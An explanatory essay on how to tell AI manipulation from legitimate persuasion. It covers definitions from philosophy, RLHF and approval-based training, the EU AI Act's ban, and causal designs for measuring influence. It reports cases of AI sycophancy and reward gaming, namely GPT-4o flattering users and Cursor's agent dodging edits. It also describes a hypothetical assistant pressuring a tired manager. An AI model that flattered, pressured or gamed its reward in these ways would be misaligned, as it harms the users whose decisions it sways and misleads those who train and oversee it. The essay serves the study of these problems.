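# Measuring manipulation and legitimate persuasion in decisions influenced by AI

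## Background: why approval alone does not show how it was won

An AI system influences a decision when a person who has used it chooses differently than they would have without it. It can do so through reasons, by supplying facts that the person weighs and that change their view of an option. Influence can also work through the circumstances of the judgement, such as how tired the person is or what other options they have. Most writers call influence through reasons "rational persuasion" and reserve "manipulation" for influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, though they disagree about where to draw the line. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The difference is hard to measure because persuasion and manipulation have the same visible result, the person's agreement.

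### The supplier contract

An AI assistant asks a manager to approve a two-year contract with a packaging supplier. The contract sets a price per unit, a penalty for late delivery and a fee for leaving early.

In the briefing version, the assistant writes to the manager on a Tuesday morning. It compares the price with last year's, names the two main risks (the supplier has a single warehouse, and the exit fee is high) and lists two other suppliers with their quotes. The manager reads this, asks a question about the exit fee and approves.

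In the Friday version, the assistant sends its request at 5:50 on a Friday evening. It says that everyone else has agreed, and it shows the contract next to a clearly worse one that is more expensive and slower. The manager approves the contract.

The contract and the entry in the company's records are the same in both versions. Every sentence of the Friday version may also be true. The others may really have agreed, and the more expensive contract may be on offer. If so, a check for false statements would find none in either version.

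The *evaluator* is the person whose judgement or approval the AI seeks. Here it is the manager; elsewhere it may be a user who wants advice, a customer, someone overseeing a software agent, or a paid rater. *Consent* is the evaluator's agreement to an option, in the form of a choice, an approval or a commitment that someone can record. This definition requires less than those in medicine or law, where consent has to be informed and free. Even a reflexive click counts as consent, because we are trying to find out whether the agreement was more than that.

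*Outcome quality* is how good the option is for the evaluator, by a standard set before anyone tries to influence the choice. For example, the manager's company might write down in January that it will judge packaging contracts by their two-year cost and their share of on-time deliveries. If the standard is set afterwards, the assistant's message can shape it, since a manager who has just read three paragraphs about delivery times may well decide that delivery times are what counts.

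The *evaluator's state* covers the conditions under which the evaluator judges, including mood, fatigue, time pressure, attachment to the assistant, social pressure and the alternative used for comparison. The comparison counts because it changes how the contract looks without changing the contract, even though it is not a state of mind. The Friday version uses the late hour, the colleagues and the worse alternative.

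Discussions of manipulation often compare cases that differ in both method and result. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post from Google DeepMind, contrasts an AI model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision that improves their well-being with a model that uses fear to push them into a decision that harms their health. In the contract example the result is the same either way, so harm can't show which method was used. Approving a good contract on Friday does no damage that week. But if the next contract is bad, an honest briefing will show that and the manager will probably refuse, whereas the hour, the colleagues and the worse alternative can work just as well as they did for the good one.

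### Where AI systems seek approval

People now get a lot of advice from chat assistants. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and practical guidance is one of its main uses. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of some 639,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults and found that 31% of those who use chatbots at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support, which includes help with decisions. Their respondents came from an online panel and 93% had tried a chatbot, well above the 58% in another British survey of 2026, so the 31% describes regular users, not the public. Someone who asks a chatbot about a failing relationship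 is quite likely upset, so the evaluator's state is part of the conversation from the start, whether or not the assistant uses it.

People also approve what AI agents do. An agent carries out a task in steps, and many agents ask for permission before a step that could do damage. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without looking, a habit it had already called "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It published the figure to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But most of the commands are probably routine and safe, as Anthropic grants, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those too, so the approval rate is equally consistent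 with attention and inattention.

### Training on approval

Human approval also shapes a model before most people use it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three steps of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by how much raters would like it. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

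This arrangement relies heavily on raters' choices, which are not direct measurements of quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no settled preference on contested questions and form one on the spot, influenced by wording, time pressure and context. The paper accepts that when one answer is clearly better, ratings probably reflect stable preferences.

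A little mathematics shows how a passing state can end up inside a model. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the scores depend on the rater's state s as well:

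P(A over B, in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

Suppose A and B are equally good, but A is more flattering. Rested raters split evenly, while tired raters score A one point higher than B. If half the comparisons come from tired raters, A wins about 62% of them all. The reward model has no information about tiredness, so it fits the 62% by scoring A about 0.47 higher than B. Hiring more raters in the same proportions does not correct this. These figures rest on an assumed effect of tiredness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no evidence that the effect occurs. They also have in mind strain from the raters' working conditions. An answer that itself flatters or hurries the rater would produce the same pattern in the data.

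Some companies skip the paid raters and train on what users accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor does this for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

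0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best to show a suggestion whenever p is above 25%. It also does better whenever p goes up, for any reason. One more acceptance in a hundred is worth the same if the code improved or if the programmer was pressing Tab without reading. A code suggestion has little room to put pressure on anyone. An assistant that holds a conversation has much more.

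It is harder to fool users than to game a fixed test, though, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue about Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can ship a new version of the agent every five hours. People with work to finish notice when the agent fails, and a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". The reward did not always do so. At one point the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The team noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward.

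In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward along with several other changes. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it largely on that evidence. The users' approval had not revealed the problem. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the release was "the wrong call". The company's early view was that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy, so the ratings may not have been solely responsible.

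If a model can win approval more easily by influencing the evaluator's state of mind than by improving its answer, training on approval will tend to favour that influence, even if the model does not intend to manipulate anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that current training methods "may reward models for manipulating users".

### Four tools for measuring influence

Whether the assistant's message changed anything depends on what the manager would have done without it, which usage records cannot show. Anthropic acknowledges in its work on personal guidance that the transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

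Experiments estimate what people would have decided without the influence by using a *control group*, people who face the same decision without it. Suppose 100 managers receive the contract with no message from the assistant, and 60 approve it. Another 100 receive the Friday version, and 75 approve. About 60 of those 75 would probably have approved anyway.

That inference holds only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Researchers use *random assignment* to make them alike, having a computer decide by chance what each manager receives. If the assistant had chosen its own targets, it might have sent the Friday message to managers who approve everything, and the 15 extra approvals would reflect the managers rather than the message. Random assignment still leaves some chance differences between the groups, and the usual allowance for these is a 95% confidence interval. With 100 managers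 in each group, the interval for the difference in approvals runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group receives. King describes a design that randomly assigns people to have no AI, an AI that is not explicitly instructed to manipulate, or an AI that is. Comparing the third group with the first measures the combined effect of the AI and the instruction, while comparing it with the second isolates the effect of the instruction.

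The difference between two percentages is measured in *percentage points*, which are easy to confuse with percentage change. A rise from 60% to 75% is 15 percentage points, but it is a 25% increase, because 15 is a quarter of 60.

The *odds ratio* describes the same change another way. Odds are the number of approvals for each refusal. Without the message they are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and with the Friday version they are 75 to 25, or 3. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 2. This does not mean that the managers became twice as likely to approve, since 75% is only 1.25 times 60%. Researchers report odds ratios largely because the standard statistical model for yes-or-no answers, logistic regression, produces them. The drawback is that one ratio can stand for quite different numbers of people, depending on where approval started:

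| Approval without the message | Approval after an odds ratio of 2 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

### Why a high approval rate or a large effect is not enough

If a third group of 100 managers receives the briefing version and 75 of them approve too, both versions have an approval rate of 75%, an effect of 15 percentage points and an odds ratio of 2. The experiment is sound, but none of its figures shows whether a manager approved after weighing the exit fee or because they wanted to go home.

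An approval rate reflects the quality of the contracts, how readily these managers approve anything, and the influence of the message. Subtracting the control group's rate gives a better measure of the message's effect because it removes the approvals that would have happened anyway, but the result still combines the effects of everything in the message. Random assignment shows that the Friday version caused the extra approvals, but not whether they were due to the hour, the colleagues, or the worse contract shown alongside.

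The size of the effect doesn't show how approval was won either. If the managers knew nothing about the supplier and the contract was a bargain, an honest briefing might raise approval by 40 points. A Friday message might raise it by only 3 points, entirely through pressure, because nearly all the managers were already willing. Anyone who judged assistants by how far they move people would rank the honest one as the most dangerous.

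Most real messages will also be less clear-cut than these two. An assistant can send a fair table of prices and risks at ten to six on a Friday, so that the table accounts for some of the 15 points and the timing for some. To separate these effects, a researcher has to vary the timing, the colleagues or the comparison while keeping the contract and the facts about it constant, and decide beforehand which of those changes would count as manipulation.

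## What counts as manipulation, and what each definition would measure

Whether the hour, the colleagues or the worse contract counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have offered at least half a dozen. Three related ideas are easier to define. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein defines coercion as the threat or use of force, and would extend it to an employer who threatens dismissal. Coercion is usually open. Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. A true statement can deceive, as when an airline advertises a ticket for "just $199" and leaves out the fees. A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive change in how someone presents a choice, meant to help people choose better, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Some nudges may be manipulative, but philosophers disagree on which.

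### Six accounts

The philosopher Robert Noggle surveys the field in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without thinking. But it leaves out most everyday manipulation, because a person who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip has often thought about it a good deal. A looser version counts any influence that does not work through reasons, which is far too broad because it includes dressing well for a job interview. We could treat some appeals to emotion as reasons, but then we would need to know which ones, and that is close to the question we started with.

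Massimo Renzo, whose work Noggle discusses, holds that manipulators use the target's reasoning and interfere with it rather than bypass it, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The second possibility matters for measurement because someone can be manipulated and still decide well.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is *hidden influence*, meaning influence that works in a way people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a similar definition to AI, under which a system manipulates people when it covertly steers them towards an objective it conceals from them. The experiment measures how far people's beliefs shift. This does not show that the concealment caused the shift, since an open argument might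 have moved people just as far.

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* argues that influence can be manipulative without being hidden. In one example, a marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why the companies do it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects to making manipulation depend on the target's alertness. If the influence has to stay hidden, a car dealer who plays on a buyer's pride stops being manipulative as soon as the buyer notices, though the dealer has done nothing differently. Defenders of the hidden-influence definition could say that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, which would cover the car dealer but not the advertisements.

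Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) proposes a third account, in which a manipulator tries to give someone *faulty mental states*, meaning beliefs, desires, emotions or attention that fail to meet certain standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The worse contract in the Friday version plausibly violates the standard for attention, because it fixes the manager's attention on a comparison that has little to do with whether the company should sign.

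Noggle meant faulty by the influencer's own standards, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred. On this account, someone who frightens others about a danger he sincerely believes in is not manipulating them, however absurd the danger. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard. An experimenter can compare people's beliefs with the facts, so the objective version is at least partly testable. Testing the influencer-centred version requires knowing what the influencer believes, which is a separate research problem when the influencer is a language model.

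Peer pressure and nagging can influence people without giving them false beliefs, so some writers describe manipulation as *pressure* that falls short of coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Most people who hold this view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Noggle has since tried to unite pressure and trickery in his 2025 "Mistake Account", in which trickery produces a faulty mental state, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. But the patient may not be acting against his better judgement, since he could reasonably decide to take the drug to keep a good relationship with his doctor.

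Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard *carelessness*, but switched to *indifference* in a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested somebody lazy and many manipulators plan with great care. The account is attractive for AI because indifference does not require a human mind. A system that picks whichever message gets the most approvals, regardless of whether it informs anyone, comes close to meeting the definition by construction.

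Suppose the assistant sent the manager the honest Tuesday briefing only because its records show that tables of prices get approvals. By Klenk's definition, the briefing would be manipulative even though the manager learned everything they needed to know. Nobody could discover the manipulation by reading the briefing or studying the manager.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) considers an attempt to influence a choice manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate, and more manipulative the further it falls short. He needs the word "sufficiently" because a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice is not engaging anyone's deliberation, yet few people would call that manipulation. But the word leaves the threshold open. One of his borderline cases is a health campaign which warns that people who ignore its advice will triple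 their risk of dying of heart disease. The warning would be true even if the risk rose only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein thinks such a warning can count as mild manipulation, though perhaps justified if it saves enough lives. In his later book, he offers two definitions and doubts that any single one will cover everything.

Each account would have an experimenter look for something different:

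| Account | What an experimenter would have to observe | What the observation would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Choices change while people's weighing of the facts plays no part | Guilt, nagging and peer pressure, which people often think about at length |
| Hidden influence | People cannot identify what moved them, and the effect depends on their not knowing | Open influence that works anyway |
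| Faulty mental states | Beliefs, emotions or attention move away from a standard, such as the true size of a risk | Pressure that leaves beliefs accurate; for fear or guilt, the experimenter also has to decide how much is appropriate |
| Pressure | The influencer attaches a cost to refusing, and consent rises with the cost | Framing and flattery, which threaten nothing |
| Indifference | The influencer picks the more effective message over the more informative one when the two differ | Whether the message affected anybody |
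| Insufficient reflection | People ask fewer questions, decide faster or overlook a planted flaw | Where "sufficient" lies, and choices that need little thought |

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature on the usual list is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests instead identifying the specific feature of an influence that makes people complain of manipulation, then asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. Experimenters can use this approach because experiments already vary one feature at a time.

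### Four features for AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to AI in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They focused on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, and separated four features that a definition might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. If an assistant earns reward for approvals, one chain of arrows is

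message → manager's state → approval → reward.

The manager's state lies on a path from the assistant's decision to its reward, so the assistant has an incentive to change it. A researcher can identify this incentive without human subjects if the diagram is right, but it is often unclear what the points and arrows should be. The incentive also doesn't show what the system does, since the assistant may never have discovered that Friday evenings work. Conversely, a model trained to imitate internet text can learn to use guilt trips even if its objective doesn't reward changing anyone's mind.

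Carroll and colleagues say a system *intends* an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This makes no claim about consciousness. One definition they review requires that the system performed the action, that it could have done something else, and that, by its own model of the world, the action was at least as good for its goals as any alternative. The third condition is hard to check in a language model, which has no readable list of goals and expectations. They also describe a method that needs less access, which involves changing the consequences of an action and seeing whether the system adapts. Suppose an assistant sends requests on Friday evenings, when managers are tired, and the managers begin to refuse everything sent then. If the assistant moved its requests to the last minutes before a board meeting, it would look as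 if it had been planning around their fatigue. If it kept sending them on Fridays, it might only be repeating a habit, though that habit would still work on a tired manager who wasn't refusing everything.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The simplest measure is to ask them, but people can be wrong about what a system does, and the question may prompt some of them to agree that the system influenced them. People can also be unaware of influence that isn't manipulative. Few people understand how a recommender system chooses what to show them, so even its honest recommendations are somewhat covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation on average, but cautions that relying on it can backfire.

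Carroll and colleagues quote a counterfactual definition of *harm*, in which an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. How the person would have changed without the system is a better baseline than her condition beforehand, because people change anyway, and many changes are good, as when a news service corrects someone's beliefs. For a single decision, a control group provides this comparison. The comparison is much harder to make for an assistant that someone has used daily for a year, because without it they would have been asking somebody else.

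An assistant can have some of these features without the others. It may have an incentive it never acts on, or do harm that nobody planned. Carroll and colleagues therefore do not insist on one combination. They conclude that without an agreed definition and reliable tools, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate by accident.

### Four hard cases

*A graphic but accurate cancer warning.* A cigarette packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung, and a smoker who already knew the risks decides to quit. If every non-rational influence is manipulation, so is this photograph, which most people would take as a reason to reject that definition. The photograph is not a hidden influence. If manipulation means producing faulty mental states, the question is whether the fear fits the danger. Researchers could test this by asking smokers to estimate their risk before and after seeing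 the photograph. If smokers had underestimated the risk and the photograph brought them closer to the truth, it corrected a faulty belief. If it pushed their estimates well past the true figure, there would be some reason to call it manipulative. Under Klenk's definition, we would also need to know whether the health ministry cared that the photograph conveyed the danger or would have used anything that cut sales.

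A surgeon tells patients that 90% of people survive an operation. The surgeon could equally have said that 10% die, and there is some evidence that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. The surgeon has not lied to patients or pressured them. But if manipulation is hidden influence, a surgeon who chose the wording for its effect is manipulating patients, because they probably don't notice that effect.

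Sunstein's examples suggest a milder verdict. He sees a good argument that stressing what people could lose, rather than what they could gain, is not manipulative, because they can still work out the overall effect. A patient who hears "90% survive" can work out that 10% die, but someone who hears only that a risk has tripled can't tell how large the risk is. The surgeon might also argue that every doctor has to mention one figure first. The Stanford entry answers this well with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a job rival out of the door.

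Klenk borrows a case of an open guilt appeal from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. If manipulation is pressure, Mike manipulates and the surgeon does not, but both answers reverse if manipulation is hidden influence.

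Defenders of the hidden-influence view can answer that Janice knew what her father was doing and could weigh it. On their view, he coerced her if she could not resist, and otherwise she acted on a bad reason. But "coerced" seems too strong for a weekend of reproaches, and "a bad reason" leaves out Mike's part. The faulty-states view also has trouble with the case, because its verdict depends on whose standards apply. Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, so by his own standards he is not trying to give her a faulty emotion, but an outsider may find the guilt out of all proportion. Some of what he tells her is relevant information, since her parents really will worry and she may care about that. An experiment that recorded only whether she cancelled would not separate her concern for her parents from the guilt.

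*Flattery followed by true advice.* The assistant tells the manager that nobody else in the company reads contracts as closely, and then explains, accurately, that the exit fee is high but the supplier is still the best of the three. Only the advice is rational persuasion. Sunstein would ask whether the praise was meant to influence the manager's choice. He notes that taking someone to lunch to cheer them up is not manipulation if there is no attempt to influence their choices.

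A researcher could send the same advice with and without the compliment and compare approvals, but a difference would be ambiguous, because the manager might have approved because they felt good or because the compliment made them read the advice properly. Repeating the experiment with a poor contract and equally honest advice against it would help. If flattered managers refuse more often, the compliment has made them take the advice more seriously, which is hard to describe as bypassing their judgement. If they approve more often, the compliment has led them to go against the advice and accept a contract that the facts did not support.

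### Why the outcome cannot settle it

All four of these influences could lead to a good decision. The smoker lives longer, the operation succeeds, the city was dangerous that week, and the supplier delivers on time. It may seem that nothing is then left to complain about. The argument against judging by outcomes runs as follows:

1. Whether an influence was manipulation depends on how it worked on the person, or on how the influencer chose it.
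2. The outcome is the option the person ends up with, together with how good that option is for them.
3. Rational persuasion and manipulation can lead the same person to the same option.
4. So two cases can have the same outcome when only one of them involved manipulation.
5. So a test that looks only at the outcome cannot tell them apart.

The contract example supports the third premise, since the manager signs the same document on Tuesday and on Friday. A critic could widen the second premise's definition of "outcome" to include losing control over one's own decision. Carroll and colleagues mention the argument that even beneficial manipulation often does harm in this sense. But to know whether the manager had lost control, we would have to find out how the assistant won the approval, so the wider test would be an outcome test only in name.

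A harm-based definition rejects the first premise. Barnhill has proposed that manipulation makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against their interests. Sunstein replies that a dealer can manipulate you into buying a car that you go on to enjoy. He says we might think the dealer's conduct was justified, but it was still manipulation. That seems right, and a definition that excluded such cases would be awkward to use, because researchers would have to wait months to see how the car ran before they could classify the sales talk.

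The argument applies to single cases, but outcomes over many decisions are evidence. If an assistant wins approval for bad contracts as easily as for good ones, something other than the contracts' merits is producing the approvals. This would not prove manipulation, since the managers may sign whatever reaches them.

### The European Union's legal test

European law makes harm part of the test. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks the ban into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

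1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques that people do not consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the words of the Act that Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes.
3. The purpose of the techniques, or their effect, is to distort materially how a person or a group behaves. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and result in a decision they would not otherwise have made.
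4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these conditions. They call for a plausible causal link between the technique and its effects. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission considers techniques purposefully manipulative if they are designed to influence, alter or control someone's behaviour, or objectively aim to do so, and that merely incidental manipulation may not count. Even the Tuesday briefing might count as designed to influence behaviour, so the distinction between persuasion and manipulation depends mostly on the third condition.

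An experiment can test part of that condition, since a control group shows roughly how many managers would have approved without the Friday message. Nobody can tell which managers changed their minds, but the condition covers groups as well as individuals, so showing that the message influenced some of them may be enough. The experiment doesn't measure whether the message appreciably impaired the managers' ability to make an informed decision. That needs a separate measurement, and the condition doesn't specify how much impairment counts as appreciable.

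Now suppose that the contract was a good one. The Friday message may meet the first three conditions, but it fails the fourth, so manipulation that leads to a good outcome is normally legal under this article. Being legal doesn't make it persuasion, because harm is a separate condition and a technique can be manipulative under the second condition without hurting anyone. The Act also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", so one good contract is a weak defence if the company's assistant would use the same means to get a ruinous contract signed.

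A ban can sensibly require harm because manipulation occurs in advertising, political campaigns, friendships and families, and Sunstein argues that the burden of policing all of it would generally far outweigh the benefit. A researcher measuring manipulation has no such reason to require harm, and one who used the legal test would record the Friday message as harmless. The ban also does not cover training before release, because the Act does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market (Privacy World, *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). An assistant can therefore learn from paid raters which kinds of pressure win approval before the ban applies to it.

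## Separating the merits of an option from the state of the evaluator

To find out how much of an approval rate comes from pressure, a researcher needs a model of how a message leads to a decision. Call the assistant's approach M and the manager's consent C. In the simplest model, M affects C by two routes. It can change B, the manager's beliefs about the merits of the contract, and it can change S, the manager's state:

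M → B → C

M → S → C

Outcome quality, Q, also affects beliefs, because a manager will usually think better of a good contract than of a bad one. The researcher therefore uses the same contract throughout.

The two routes do not correspond exactly to persuasion and manipulation. A lie about the exit fee would work through B, so the researcher has to compare the managers' beliefs with the contract before counting anything as a merits effect. A good night's sleep works through S and is unobjectionable, so we still need a definition to decide which state effects are manipulation.

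### Three effects and their formulas

Let C(b, s) be a manager's answer (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) when their beliefs are b and their state is s. B₁ and S₁ are the beliefs and state the manager would have after the message, and B₀ and S₀ are those they would have without it. E means the average over all managers.

The *total effect* is the difference that the whole message makes:

TE = E[C(B₁, S₁)] − E[C(B₀, S₀)].

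An ordinary experiment with a control group estimates this.

The *controlled direct effect* is the difference the message makes when every manager holds the same beliefs, b:

CDE(b) = E[C(b, S₁)] − E[C(b, S₀)].

"Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through beliefs. A researcher could approximate the direct effect by having all the managers study a fact sheet until they can answer questions about it, then sending the Friday message to half of them.

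The *path-specific effect* through the state lets beliefs differ from one manager to the next:

PSE(S) = E[C(B₀, S₁)] − E[C(B₀, S₀)].

Each manager keeps the beliefs they would have had without the message, but is in the state that the message would produce.

These definitions follow *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), which uses a medical example to show how the last two can differ. A patient takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none, the drug has no effect. If we give the patient a fixed dose of aspirin, the drug works. Similarly, a late hour might sway only managers who already know that the price is low. If nobody would know the price without the message, the path-specific effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect among well-informed managers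 is not.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher can supply better information and a change of state separately, and randomly assigns managers to four groups. The approval rates are:

| | Usual state | Changed state |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual information** | 40% | 60% |
| **Better information** | 55% | 70% |

Together the two influences raise approval by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. How much of that we attribute to the evaluator's state depends on which influence we count first. If we count the state first, it accounts for 20 points (40% to 60%) and information adds the other 10. If we count information first, it accounts for 15 points (40% to 55%) and the state adds the other 15.

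The two answers differ because the influences interact. Separately they are worth 15 and 20 points, which would make 35, but together they are worth only 30. The interaction is

70 − 55 − 60 + 40 = −5 points.

One likely reason is that either influence alone would persuade some managers, so adding the other gains no further approval from them. If neither influence puts anyone off, there must be at least 5 such managers in every 100. There could be as many as 15, offset by 10 others who approve only when they get both. When a manager who needed only one influence gets both, it makes little sense to ask which one won the approval, and more data would not settle it.

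Pearl proved a general version of this, in which the total effect of a change equals its effect through one route minus the effect of undoing it through the other route. In the example, changing the state alone adds 20 points. Taking the better information away from managers who have both influences changes approval by −10 points, so the total effect is 20 − (−10) = 30 points. The order matters unless each influence adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

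In *A unification of mediation and interaction*, VanderWeele (2014) avoids choosing an order by dividing the total effect into parts due to mediation alone, interaction alone, both, and neither. A *mediator* is a variable on the route between cause and outcome, here the manager's beliefs. The state change without new information contributes 20 points (neither), the information alone contributes 15 (mediation), and the combination contributes −5 (both). The part due to interaction alone is zero in this example. The formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* show that this part is zero when the comparison level of the mediator is the one people would have had anyway. Older two-way splits are special cases of VanderWeele's, and in this example they differ only in which part includes the −5.

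A researcher should therefore report all four approval rates, the state effect with and without the information, and the interaction. Averaging each influence's effect with and without the other gives 17.5 points for the state and 12.5 for information, which is a reasonable summary if the researcher says that averaging is a convention. The researcher should also state the scale used to measure the interaction. If approval with both influences had been 73.3%, the interaction would have been −1.7 percentage points, but there would have been no interaction in odds ratios, because the odds ratio for both influences together would have equaled the product of the two separate ones.

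Interactions are also hard to estimate precisely. With 100 managers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction estimate of −5 points runs from about −24 to 14 points. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would require about 1,440 managers per group.

### Why measuring the state afterwards is not enough

In a simpler experiment, the researcher would randomly assign only the Friday message, ask the managers how hurried they feel, and then record their decisions. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, call this the single-experiment design and describe it as the most common approach. If the managers who feel hurried approve more often, hurry may not be the cause, because the researcher did not assign it at random. New managers, for instance, might be both easier to hurry and readier to approve.

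The analysis works only under an assumption called *sequential ignorability*. Among managers who received the same message and have the same recorded background, how hurried they feel must be unrelated to how they would answer in any given condition. The researcher can adjust for traits recorded before the message, but the usual adjustment doesn't work for anything the message changed, such as irritation with the assistant. Imai and colleagues calculated the range of indirect effects that are possible without the assumption when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no, and found that it always includes zero. The researcher therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether hurry raised or lowered approval.

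In a study of attitudes to immigration, Brader and colleagues showed people a news story, varying its tone and whether a photograph showed a Latino or a white immigrant. People who saw the negative story with the Latino photograph were the most anxious and the most opposed to immigration. This is consistent with anxiety changing their opinions, but the experiment did not assign anxiety at random, so people who already disliked immigration may have found the story more upsetting.

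A second experiment on the mediator does not necessarily reveal the message's effect through that mediator. Suppose one experiment shows that the message makes managers feel hurried, and another shows that hurrying managers raises approval. The message could still lower approval through hurry. Imagine that 30 managers in 100 feel hurried by the message and would approve unless hurried. Another 50 ignore the message's deadline but would approve only if something else hurried them, and the last 20 never change their answer. Hurrying everyone would then raise approval by 20 points, but the message lowers approval by 30 points through hurry because it hurries only the managers who respond by refusing.

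Imai and colleagues propose stronger designs. In their *parallel design*, researchers randomly split the sample in half and run a different experiment on each half. The first experiment assigns only the message, and the second assigns both the message and the mediator. Subtracting the direct effect found in the second from the total effect found in the first gives the indirect effect only if the message and the mediator do not interact for any individual. An average interaction of zero is not enough. They construct a population in which the average is zero and the formula gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. Their *crossover design* puts each person through both message conditions, fixing the mediator the second time at the value it took the first time. This design requires that the first round not affect the second, which is doubtful when a manager decides on the same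 contract twice.

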